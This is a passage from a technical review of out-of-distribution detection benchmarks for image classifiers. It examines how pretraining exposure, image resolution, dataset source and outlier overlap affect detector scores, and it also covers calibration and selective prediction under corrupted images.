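The explanation agrees with results from NINCO, where CLIP networks improved considerably when they were fine-tuned on a labelled subset of ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K. If Miyai and colleagues are right, the effect of having seen an unknown class depends on whether the network learned to treat it as a class.

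Updating the whole network nearly closes the gap. With CIFAR-10 as ID and ImageNet-30 as OOD, full fine-tuning reduced MoCo v2's deficit from 26.4 points to 4.1 and DINO's from 18.2 to 0.3. Miyai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the backbone lose information about the OOD classes. Alternatively, training on ID labels may group the ID images more tightly, so that fewer OOD images land among them. The large gaps apply to frozen backbones, and the fully fine-tuned networks in most ImageNet-1K comparisons probably have much smaller ones.

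### Familiar classes or sharper pictures?

The unfamiliar images in the main experiment are also all blurred, while the ImageNet images are sharp. Miyai and colleagues used versions of LSUN and iSUN that had been reduced to 32 × 32 pixels and then enlarged to 224 × 224. The CIFAR images were already small and were enlarged in the same way.

Some of the "unfamiliar" sets also have familiar content. CIFAR-100 includes lions and tigers, and CIFAR-10 includes cats and dogs. All of these appear in ImageNet-1K, so the backbones' training data already included many sharper pictures of these animals. The comparison therefore changes sharpness along with exposure, and in the CIFAR pairs, sharpness changes more than class novelty does.

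An appendix provides a better control, using sharp photographs of plants from iNaturalist and scenes from SUN, all chosen to exclude ImageNet-1K classes. It reports AUROC for MSP, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and the ResNet-50 as the backbone.

| Pretraining | ImageNet-30 (sharp, familiar classes) | iNaturalist (sharp, other classes) | SUN (sharp, other classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 95.77% | 87.31% | 89.85% |
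| BYOL | 86.02% | 83.63% | 88.40% |
| SwAV | 81.05% | 87.45% | 88.69% |
| MoCo v2 | 69.39% | 73.79% | 78.69% |

For SwAV, the gap to the supervised network falls from almost 15 points on ImageNet-30 to about one on SUN and disappears on iNaturalist. BYOL's gap also mostly closes. Sharpness alone can't explain the ImageNet-30 results for these two networks, since the images in all three datasets are sharp.

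MoCo v2, by contrast, trails the supervised network by an average of 2.5 points on the three blurred sets, by 12.3 points on the two sharp sets without ImageNet classes, and by 26.4 points on ImageNet-30. Its deficit therefore grows by roughly 10 points with the change to sharp images and by another 14 with the change to ImageNet classes. This division is approximate, because plants, scenes and ImageNet objects also differ in how much they resemble the CIFAR-10 classes.

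The same table suggests that exposure to the "unknown" classes helps the supervised network and hurts SwAV. The supervised network gains about 7 points on ImageNet-30 relative to its average on iNaturalist and SUN, while SwAV loses about 7. Half of the gap between them on ImageNet-30 thus comes from the supervised network doing better on classes it was trained to label. Interpreting a low self-supervised score only as a weakness overlooks this advantage.

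The appendix check covers only the ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10, while the 33-point gap for DINO comes from a transformer with CIFAR-100 as ID. SUN may also contain stray ImageNet objects, as Places does, in which case it isn't entirely a set of unseen classes.

### Does k-NN solve the problem?

To fix this, Miyai and colleagues propose applying k-NN directly to the frozen backbone, which bypasses the last layer and its class boundaries. They argue that large pretrained networks distinguish individual images well enough for this to work, even when classes are scattered. With CIFAR-100 as ID and ImageNet-30 as OOD, k-NN raised MoCo v2's AUROC from 49.23% to 100.00% and scored at least 99.95% with all seven backbones.

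These near-perfect scores may reflect differences in resolution more than differences in class. Every ID training image in this test is an enlarged 32 × 32 picture, and the OOD images are much sharper, so a detector can separate the two groups without recognising anything in them. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a simple model of low-level image statistics can detect a change in appearance almost perfectly. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) finds that seven detectors reject many images whose appearance has changed but which the classifier still labels correctly.

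For CIFAR-100, Miyai and colleagues kept 13 of the ImageNet-30 classes as OOD data, including "digital clock", although CIFAR-100 has a clock class. If one in 13 OOD images showed a clock and the clocks scored like ordinary ID images, no detector could exceed an AUROC of about 96%. The k-NN detector reached 100.00%, so it separated digital clocks from the ID images as well as it did the other 12 classes. A difference in sharpness between the two datasets would explain this more simply than a difference between digital clocks and most of the clocks in CIFAR-100, although they may also look different.

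When the resolution matches, k-NN loses its advantage. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, it scored 76.97% to 83.83% on the four ResNet-50 backbones, while MSP scored 84.84% to 88.31%. Miyai and colleagues interpret this as a difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, and say that a pretrained network may lack the information it needs for low-resolution pictures. The published tables don't include a control for resolution. A direct one would be to shrink the ImageNet-30 images to 32 × 32, enlarge them again and repeat the test. If k-NN still scored close to 100%, resolution could not be the reason.

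Blur is not an obvious cue on Caltech-101, because its images are ordinary photographs, like the ImageNet images used as OOD. On this dataset, k-NN still raised MoCo v2's score from 85.36% to 96.36% and DINO's from 94.73% to 97.89%, but it made almost no difference for the supervised transformer. Ignoring the last layer therefore seems to help the self-supervised backbones, though by less than the CIFAR results suggest.

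ViM, which uses both logits and features, is the most reliable option in the paper. With CIFAR-10 as ID, it scored about 90% on CIFAR-100 images and 100.00% on ImageNet-30 for every ResNet-50 backbone. The ImageNet-30 score has the same problem with resolution as the k-NN scores, but the CIFAR-100 score doesn't, and it is well above k-NN's.

### CLIP with a linear probe

Miyai and colleagues applied the same test to CLIP, using a linear probe instead of matching images to class names. They note that people use CLIP this way when words don't describe the classes well. Under their assumption about web photographs, all the OOD sets count as familiar. The scores are AUROC for MSP, with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and ViT-B/16 as the architecture.

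| Pretraining | ID accuracy | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist | Places | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 80.32% | 93.42% | 84.78% | 81.75% | 81.91% |
| CLIP | 82.39% | 68.04% | 71.66% | 61.41% | 61.09% |
| OpenCLIP (LAION-2B) | 83.05% | 73.54% | 80.06% | 73.34% | 73.05% |

CLIP does much worse than the supervised network on every set, even though it classifies better. Miyai and colleagues conclude that their analysis extends to CLIP, whose training also scatters the familiar images. But the experiment has no unfamiliar set for comparison, so it can't show whether CLIP is weak on familiar images specifically or on OOD images in general.

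The comparison with OpenCLIP also makes simple exposure an unlikely explanation. OpenCLIP's pretraining set is several times larger than CLIP's and presumably covers these subjects at least as well, yet OpenCLIP scores higher on all four sets. The two models differ in data and training details, so this doesn't refute the account based on scattered classes, but it does mean that more exposure can accompany better detection, even in models trained on captions.

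### A before-and-after comparison on NINCO

Miyai and colleagues tested ImageNet classes only on backbones that had already been trained on ImageNet. To isolate the effect of exposure, a study also needs backbones that haven't been trained on the OOD classes. NINCO allows a rough version of this comparison, because Bitterwolf and colleagues published results for networks with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, with separate figures for classes inside and outside ImageNet-21K.

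If exposure adds something beyond better features, the improvement from pretraining should be larger for the classes that ImageNet-21K contains. Let F be the mean FPR95, with a subscript for the group of classes and a superscript for the pretraining data. The extra benefit is then the difference between two differences:

$$D = \left(F_{\text{inside}}^{\text{1K}} - F_{\text{inside}}^{\text{21K}}\right) - \left(F_{\text{outside}}^{\text{1K}} - F_{\text{outside}}^{\text{21K}}\right)$$

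A positive D means that the seen classes gained more. With Mahalanobis distance, two of the architectures give opposite answers:

| Network | Classes | FPR95, ImageNet-1K only | FPR95, with ImageNet-21K | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | Outside ImageNet-21K | 56.6% | 31.7% | 24.9 points |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | Inside ImageNet-21K | 60.6% | 26.8% | 33.8 points |
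| ConvNeXt-B | Outside ImageNet-21K | 59.3% | 31.0% | 28.3 points |
| ConvNeXt-B | Inside ImageNet-21K | 66.8% | 52.6% | 14.2 points |

D is 8.9 points for the ViT, as we would expect if seeing the classes in pretraining helped. It is −14.1 points for the ConvNeXt, so pretraining helped that model more with classes that weren't in the pretraining data.

The published figures cover seven architectures with both kinds of pretraining. Averaging them shows that the answer depends on the detector as well.

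| Detector | Average reduction, outside ImageNet-21K | Average reduction, inside ImageNet-21K | Pairs in which the inside classes gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7.1 points | 13.9 points | 7 of 7 |
| Maximum logit | 13.2 points | 23.2 points | 6 of 7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21.2 points | 13.5 points | 1 of 7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 13.9 points | 13.3 points | 2 of 7 |

The seen classes gained more with the two logit-based detectors, while the unseen classes gained more with Mahalanobis distance. With relative Mahalanobis distance, the two groups gained about equally. The data are too limited to conclude from this pattern that labelled exposure mainly lowers the network's confidence on the classes it knows.

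The main weakness is the size of the groups. One contains the 9 classes outside ImageNet-21K, and the other contains the remaining 55. Only this assignment reproduces the published averages over all 64 classes. For the pretrained ViT, for example, (9 × 31.7 + 55 × 26.8) / 64 gives the reported 27.5%, while swapping the group sizes gives 31.0%.

With only nine classes, a single class can noticeably change the average. If pretraining lowered the error on one class by an extra 45 points, the group average would move by 5. If the effect of pretraining varied across classes with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between a 9-class average and a 55-class average would have a margin of error of about 14 points, which is at least as large as every average difference in the table. The agreement of all seven pairs for MSP is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every pair uses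 the same nine classes.

The two groups also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to ImageNet-21K. Zero-shot CLIP, which was trained on captions rather than ImageNet-21K's labels, scored images by their similarity to the class names. The larger model's FPR95 was 55.7% on the nine classes and 75.2% on the other 55, and the smaller model's was 56.9% and 82.8%. Subtracting the results of networks without ImageNet-21K pretraining removes some of this difference, but easy and hard classes may not improve by the same amount when a network gets better.

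The nine classes outside ImageNet-21K may not be entirely new to the backbone, either, since the pretraining data may contain close relatives of them, which would shrink any real effect of exposure. The comparison therefore can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. But most of the gain from ImageNet-21K pretraining is unlikely to come from having seen the test classes, because error also fell on the classes outside ImageNet-21K, by an average of 7 to 21 points depending on the detector.

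### Pretraining with and without the test classes

Answering this question needs an experiment that changes the pretraining data directly. Early work on pretraining had a different aim. Miyai and colleagues report that *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) found that supervised pretraining improves OOD detection, in experiments with small datasets and full fine-tuning. That gain, like the later gains from ImageNet-21K, reflects better features and possibly also exposure to the "unknown" classes during pretraining.

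A cleaner design would split a set of candidate OOD classes into two halves, A and B. Researchers would pretrain one backbone without A and another without B, with the same number of images and the same training recipe. They would then adapt both backbones to the same ID dataset, which would contain neither half, and test each on A and B. For a detector with AUROC S, the effect of exposure is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(S_A^{\text{saw } A} - S_A^{\text{saw } B}\right) + \left(S_B^{\text{saw } B} - S_B^{\text{saw } A}\right)\right]$$

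Each half is familiar to one backbone and new to the other. If A contains harder classes, it is harder for both backbones, and the difference cancels. The same applies if one backbone is slightly better overall. Suppose the backbone that saw A scores 88% on A and 80% on B, while the one that saw B scores 82% on A and 84% on B. The backbone that saw the classes leads by 6 points on A and 4 on B, so the effect of exposure is the average, 5 points. Repeating the experiment with several random splits would show how much the result depends on the classes chosen.

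The design could also test Miyai and colleagues' explanation. If familiar classes are easy to reject because the backbone was trained with their labels, E should be positive for supervised backbones and close to zero or negative for backbones trained on the same images without labels. Their comparison can't show this directly, because every backbone in it saw the same ImageNet images.

The hardest choice is how much to remove from the pretraining data. Deleting the giraffe class leaves giraffes in the background of other safari photographs, so someone would have to check the remaining images. It also leaves zebras, camels and antelopes, from which a network can learn much of what it needs to tell a giraffe from an ID animal. Removing all hoofed animals would make the giraffe more novel, but would also remove features that might help with other mammals. A study could remove progressively wider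 groups and measure how quickly detection declines as the closest relative left in the data becomes more distant.

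## Do detectors find new classes, or images from a different source?

Most OOD benchmarks take their unknown images from other datasets, so these images can differ from the known ones in resolution, cropping, compression or photographic style as well as in class. A detector could therefore reach an AUROC of 100% by recognising only the source of each image.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need test images that change only one thing:

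| | Same source and style as ImageNet-1K | Different source or style |
|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | ImageNet-1K test images | ImageNet-R (renditions), ImageNet-C (damaged photographs) |
| **New class** | ImageNet-OOD | iNaturalist, SUN, Textures |

### Resized scenes against CIFAR

Resolution is an obvious cue when the ID dataset is CIFAR, whose images are only 32 × 32 pixels. Researchers often tested CIFAR classifiers on LSUN and TinyImageNet images resized to match. Zhang and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Tack and colleagues, left both resized sets out of OpenOOD v1.5 because the images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. For example, shrinking a photograph without smoothing it first can leave jagged edges that the ID images lack.

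Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect of such processing depends heavily on how the network was trained. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a cropped and a resized version of LSUN, along with other datasets. The table gives AUROC for ODIN.

| Training | LSUN, cropped | LSUN, resized | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.96% | 96.16% | 90.88% |
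| ARPL+CS, an open-set method | 86.25% | 95.14% | 75.97% |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of training images | 87.31% | 55.94% | 83.63% |

All three test sets show scenes. With ARPL+CS, ODIN scores 9 points higher on the resized version of LSUN than on the cropped one, but with Mixup it scores 31 points lower. Resized images are therefore not always easy to detect, but a score on them can reflect the processing more than the scenes. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since a crop also shows less of the scene.

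Wang and colleagues also examined the activations of a network trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. In the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, images of the other six classes produced much the same activations as images of the known classes. They differed only in later layers. House numbers from SVHN produced clearly different activations in the early layers, but their later activations were more similar to those of known images. A detector can thus get a strong signal from low-level appearance even when the network's later features separate the classes poorly.

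### Open-set tests and Outlier Exposure

Open-set tests mostly avoid confusing new classes with new image sources, because their known and unknown classes come from the same source. This holds even for tests that pair CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, since both are subsets of the Tiny Images collection. Wang and colleagues ran the same methods on six OOD sets and four open-set tests, averaging over five runs, and found that methods that did well on one task usually did well on the other. Maximum logit and the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number, were among the most reliable on both.

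Generalized ODIN (GODIN), a version of ODIN with a modified last layer, was an exception. It averaged 97.21% AUROC on the OOD sets, compared with 93.41% for MSP. On the open-set tests, where the source stayed nearly constant, it averaged only 86.21%, compared with 88.90% for MSP. We would expect GODIN to lose its lead there if it relied partly on source cues, although the open-set classifiers also had different and usually fewer classes to learn.

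Outlier Exposure did best on the small benchmarks. With 300,000 random images as outliers, it raised MSP's average on the six OOD sets from 93.41% to 98.57%. Wang and colleagues attribute this success largely to overlap between the auxiliary images and the test images. They measured the overlap as the average distance from each OOD test image to its K nearest auxiliary images in the network's feature space:

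$$\text{Dist}(\text{OOD}, \text{aux}) = \frac{1}{K N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} d\left(z_i,\, z^{\text{aux}}_{i,k}\right)$$

Here N is the number of test images, z_i is the feature vector of test image i, scaled to length 1, and z^aux_{i,k} is that of its k-th nearest auxiliary image. Detection was better when this distance was smaller, and a second distance measure gave the same pattern. In a combined search of the ID and auxiliary images, the nearest neighbours of the small benchmarks' OOD images came from the auxiliary set.

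At ImageNet scale, the advantage mostly disappeared. Wang and colleagues used maximum logit on ResNet-50 and took the outliers from either Places or YFCC15M, a set of about 15 million web images. The new classes came from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which has an easy and a hard set for each of four ID datasets: ImageNet, birds, cars and aircraft.

| Training | New ImageNet classes, easy | New ImageNet classes, hard | Average of all eight sets |
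|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.28% | 75.05% | 84.1% |
| Outlier Exposure with Places | 82.42% | 75.58% | 81.0% |
| Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M | 79.37% | 72.55% | 74.2% |

The averages here come from the eight individual scores. Outlier Exposure with Places helped slightly on ImageNet, so the method can help at this scale. Overlap may not explain all of the losses. A large web collection probably includes many birds, cars and aircraft, and training a network to be uncertain about them could lower its confidence on the ID classes.

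Keeping the classes in the training outliers separate from those in the test set removes the worst form of overlap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first OpenOOD didn't check for this. Some test classes were also among the outliers, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. In v1.5, the outliers for CIFAR are 597 ImageNet classes that don't appear in the test sets. With them, Outlier Exposure beats MSP on near-OOD images by 6.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 on CIFAR-100. But in each case, one of the two near-OOD sets is TinyImageNet, whose images come from the same source as the outliers, so the detector has been trained on images of the same style, though not of the same classes.

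### How ImageNet-OOD keeps the source constant

*ImageNet-OOD* introduces a test set with different classes from ImageNet-1K but only small differences otherwise. All its images come from ImageNet-21K, which was collected by the same procedure as ImageNet-1K. The test set excludes the ImageNet-1K classes and all broader and narrower versions of them. It also excludes every organism, because WordNet misses many overlaps between biological and everyday categories, such as the one between cattle and herbivores.

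A classifier may learn broader categories than its labels describe. If the only known classes were dogs and vehicles, the network might be separating animals from vehicles, and a cat could then count as an unusual example of a known class. To avoid such cases, the creators used WordNet to find the broadest categories that would still separate the ImageNet-1K classes, and excluded new classes that fell within them.

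This left 5,074 candidate classes. Comparing each with all 1,000 ID classes would have taken more than five million checks, so the creators considered only the 2,874 that share a direct parent with an ID class. They compared 13,831 pairs and rejected those that people can't reliably tell apart in photographs, such as violin and viola, or scuba diver and aqualung. The selection took 20 hours, and a final review of the images took six. The finished set has 31,807 images in 637 classes, including fried eggs and capacitors.

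Removing organisms makes the labels more reliable, but the set then can't test whether a detector rejects organisms such as giraffes. If one person did the six-hour review, they spent an average of about 0.7 seconds on each image in the final set, so the backgrounds probably still contain a few ID objects.

### Modern detectors against MSP

*ImageNet-OOD* compares nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives average AUROC for six of the detectors, with OpenImage-O as a comparison set from another source. The Max-Cosine detector compares the direction of an image's feature vector with the directions of the last layer's class weights.

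| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% |

ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it slightly on ImageNet-OOD, where the best detector beats MSP by 0.9 points. ReAct scores very low, though it did well in OpenOOD v1.5. The low score may be due to its settings, which came from earlier work and weren't retuned for each network.

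The smaller gains don't prove that source cues produced the larger ones, because ImageNet-OOD is also a harder test. A second experiment therefore compares images at a similar visual distance from ImageNet-1K. It divides ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, into 100 subsets each by the images' distance from their nearest ImageNet-1K neighbours. The distances come from a separate network pretrained without labels on other photographs.

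At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct flagged ImageNet-R images more readily than images from new classes. For the energy score, the fitted lines for AUROC against distance had intercepts of about 0.86 for ImageNet-R and 0.77 for the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. For MSP, the intervals overlapped. The result depends on how well the separate network measures visual difference. If its features understate the change from a photograph to a drawing, the ImageNet-R images are farther away than the new-class images they are matched with.

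In one example of this sensitivity, a ResNet-50 recognised a photograph of an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and all four detectors ranked it above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed in, the network still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence. MSP ranked the zoomed picture above 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but the energy score ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%.

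The paper also runs detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned no classes, so any consistent separation must come from the images' low-level statistics. The detectors tended to reject blurry ImageNet-C images and accept noisy ones, but they scored close to chance on ImageNet-OOD. These results support the claim that ImageNet-OOD closely matches ImageNet-1K in low-level appearance, though they don't show which cues a trained network uses.

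### Gains that come from misclassified images

Even the small improvement of maximum logit over MSP on ImageNet-OOD comes from an unexpected place. The AUROC for all ID images is a weighted average of two others, one for the ID images that the classifier labels correctly and one for those it gets wrong. If a is the classifier's accuracy,

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

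In separating correctly classified images from new classes, MSP scores 86.9% and maximum logit 86.3%. For misclassified images, the figures are 54.7% and 61.8%. At 76% accuracy, about that of a standard ResNet-50, the totals are 79.2% and 80.4%. Maximum logit's entire gain comes from giving higher scores to known objects that the classifier has mislabelled.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the system's purpose. A system that collects examples of new classes should not flag a misclassified zebra, because zebra isn't a new class, but a safety system should reject it because the prediction is wrong. When misclassified ID images are counted as ones to reject, MSP leads maximum logit by 86.9% to 84.1% in the paper's results.

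### Generating test images from the ID dataset

Another way to control the source is to generate the OOD images. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines OOD data by its similarity to the ID images in appearance and in class. "Near OoD" images look similar but show no ID class, while "shifted" images look different but show an ID class. Both kinds were made with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images resembling a training set.

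They measured visual similarity by comparing two images' activations in a pretrained network. To judge whether an image still belonged to a known class, they used an ensemble of T classifiers and computed how much their predictions disagreed:

$$I(x) = H\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x)\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\left(p_t(x)\right)$$

H is entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads over many classes. If two classifiers are each certain of a different class, I is ln 2, or about 0.69. If both give 50% to each of the same two classes, they are uncertain but agree, so I is 0. The near-OOD generator is designed to produce images with high visual similarity and high disagreement, and the generator of shifted images is designed to produce ones with low similarity and low disagreement.

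The generated images were harder to detect than the usual OOD images. With softmax entropy as the score, ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, reached an AUROC of 91.36% on ImageNet-O and 84.70% on the generated near-OOD images. All four transformers in the ImageNet comparison ranked in the same order on both sets. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that researchers may not need a separate OOD dataset to evaluate detection.

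That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Four networks from one family are weak evidence of whether different detectors would keep their order, and agreement with ImageNet-O is weak validation because that set has its own flaws. The images are also hard partly because Mukhoti and colleagues kept only those with moderate disagreement, which discarded the ones an ensemble would most easily reject. Many of the remaining images look like patches of a known class in the wrong arrangement, so they test sensitivity to scrambled objects more than to new ones.

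Generated images may be more useful as outliers during training, because they don't require images from the test set's source. For a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure with generated images raised AUROC from 81.46% to 87.23% on SVHN and from 81.84% to 85.63% on TinyImageNet.

### Full-spectrum evaluation

Full-spectrum evaluation penalises a detector for rejecting known classes when they appear in an unfamiliar style. Zhang and colleagues leave the OOD sets unchanged but add images of ID classes that differ in style or source to the ID test set. For ImageNet-1K, these are 10,000 corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

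Zhang and colleagues report that this change significantly challenges every current approach. *ImageNet-OOD* provides results that roughly indicate the size of the drop. When the known half of a test combines several sets, the test's AUROC is the average of the sets' AUROCs, weighted by the number of images. The estimate below combines 45,000 ordinary ImageNet-1K images, 10,000 from ImageNet-C and 30,000 from ImageNet-R as the known half, and uses ImageNet-OOD as the unknown half.

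| Detector | ImageNet-1K only | ImageNet-C only | ImageNet-R only | Estimated combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 65.7% |
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 63.0% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 60.4% |
| ASH | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 64.5% |

The estimated drop is 14 points for MSP and 19 for ViM. These estimates are not OpenOOD's own result, which uses other OOD sets and also includes ImageNet-V2. MSP's 48.0% on ImageNet-R means a rendition of a known class is slightly more likely to score below a photograph of a new class than above it. The other three detectors do worse.

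The detectors reject many altered images that the classifier labels correctly, which makes an AUROC below 50% harder to accept than if the classifier couldn't recognise those images anyway. The next table gives the share of correctly classified images that the detectors reject when the threshold is set to reject 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
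|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |

Maximum logit loses no more correct answers than MSP on ordinary photographs, but it loses 17 points more on ImageNet-R. A standard benchmark can't show this difference.

Zhang and colleagues found that several augmentation methods, which train on altered images, somewhat improved detection in both standard and full-spectrum tests. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 78.17% to 82.16% in the standard test and raised classification accuracy by about 1.5 points.

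### Should a detector flag a change in appearance?

Full-spectrum evaluation is based on the mainstream view that detectors should tolerate covariate shift, because the main goal of machine learning is to generalise. Wang and colleagues think detecting the shift can also be useful. In their example, a self-driving car's vision system learned to recognise other cars in daylight. At night the classes are the same, but the system is likely to make more mistakes, and a warning could be valuable before anyone knows which images it will get wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore treat detecting new classes and detecting changed appearance as separate tasks.

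Detector rankings can reverse depending on whether the goal is to flag or accept images in a new style, because sensitivity to style helps with the first goal and hurts with the second. When the goal is to flag ImageNet-R images, Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 has an AUROC of 86.71% with maximum logit and 80.53% with MSP. When the goal is to accept those images and reject new classes, *ImageNet-OOD* reports 40.4% for maximum logit and 48.0% for MSP.

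A compromise is to accept altered images only when the classifier labels them correctly, as Averly and Chao proposed. Wang and colleagues turn a similar idea into a measure called Outlier-Aware Accuracy. At a given threshold, it counts accepted images with the right label and rejected images that the classifier would have mislabelled:

$$\text{OAA} = \frac{n_{\text{accepted, right}} + n_{\text{rejected, wrong}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

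Suppose a test has 100 drawings of known classes, of which the classifier classifies 60 correctly, and 100 images of new classes. The detector accepts 50 of those 60 drawings, and rejects 30 of the other 40 and 70 of the new-class images. The OAA is then (50 + 30 + 70) / 200, or 75%. For the standard ResNet-50, the OAA averaged over thresholds was 0.661 for MSP, 0.658 for maximum logit and 0.655 for the energy score, so maximum logit's large lead on ImageNet-R disappears.

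This compromise suits a system that only needs to avoid wrong answers, but it makes the correct response depend on the classifier. One network should accept a drawing that another should reject, so the two no longer take the same test. The compromise also doesn't help the driver who wants to know that night has fallen even when the labels are still correct. A benchmark that reports separate scores for altered images of known classes and for new classes would let both kinds of user apply their own policy.

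## Do uncertainty benchmarks have the same problem?

An OOD benchmark tests whether a system rejects images of unknown classes. Most uncertainty benchmarks instead test whether a classifier's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones on known classes. The backbone should know those classes, so pretraining on them doesn't undermine the test. The pretraining data can still change the result if they contain the test images themselves, image styles the benchmark treats as unfamiliar, or classes it treats as new.

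### Calibration and selective prediction

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the images that it labels with 80% confidence, it should get 80% right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort N test images into m bins by confidence, often 15, and average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin B_j:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\bigr|$$

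Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.6. It gets four of the first five right and two of the others. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 15%.

In selective prediction, the classifier answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains, for example by passing the image to an expert. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier in the example has 50% coverage and 20% selective risk, compared with a 40% error rate if it answers every image. AUROC also applies here and is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example it is 71%, counting ties as half.

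Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, the companion to their COOD paper, give an example in which ECE and AUROC rank two models in opposite order. Model A is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 50% because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Model B is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 on right answers and 0.4 on wrong ones. Its ECE is 40%, but its AUROC is 100%, and a user who ignores every answer with confidence below 0.5 never acts on a mistake.

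Neither measure shows how well a system detects unknown classes. A detector that gave every ID image the same score and every giraffe image a lower one would detect OOD images perfectly, but it couldn't distinguish misclassified zebras from correctly classified ones.

### How overlap could affect the scores

Most uncertainty benchmarks use ImageNet-1K or one of the CIFAR datasets as ID data. For the shifted test data, they keep the classes and change the images, as in ImageNet-C or ImageNet-V2. Accuracy usually falls on these images, and confidence should fall with it.

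ImageNet-C consists of altered copies of ImageNet test images. If a web-scale pretraining set contains the originals, the backbone has been trained on images closely related to the "shifted" ones. ImageNet-V2 uses new photographs rather than altered copies, but a web-scale pretraining set could include those too.

Leaked test images would probably improve both calibration and selective prediction scores, but not equally. Suppose a network labels 80% of new images correctly, always with a confidence of 0.9, so its ECE is 10%. If a tenth of the test images had leaked, and the network got all of those right with a confidence of 1, the ECE would fall only to 9%. Selective risk would fall more at low coverage, because the leaked images would have the highest confidence. At 10% coverage, it would fall from 20% to zero.

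### Calibration under corruption, without pretraining

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They tested each network on 80 corrupted versions of its test set, made with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. Their training recipes have no pretraining stage, so pretraining overlap can't explain the results.

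They compared an ordinary classifier with several ways of improving its confidence estimates. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, chosen on held-out ID images. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages repeated predictions, and last-layer dropout does this only to the inputs of the final layer. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over the corrupted test sets.

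| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling works well on ordinary test images, but the temperature that suits them is often wrong for corrupted ones. On ImageNet, its upper-quartile error is more than twice that of the ensemble. Size alone doesn't explain the ensemble's advantage, since doubling the number of filters in single CIFAR-10 networks didn't improve their calibration under medium or heavy corruption.

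The ranking of methods depends partly on the ID dataset. Dropout and the ensemble have the lowest median errors on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but last-layer dropout is worse than the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and about as good as temperature scaling on ImageNet. Tuning may explain part of this difference, because Ovadia and colleagues tuned the methods' settings on every dataset except ImageNet.

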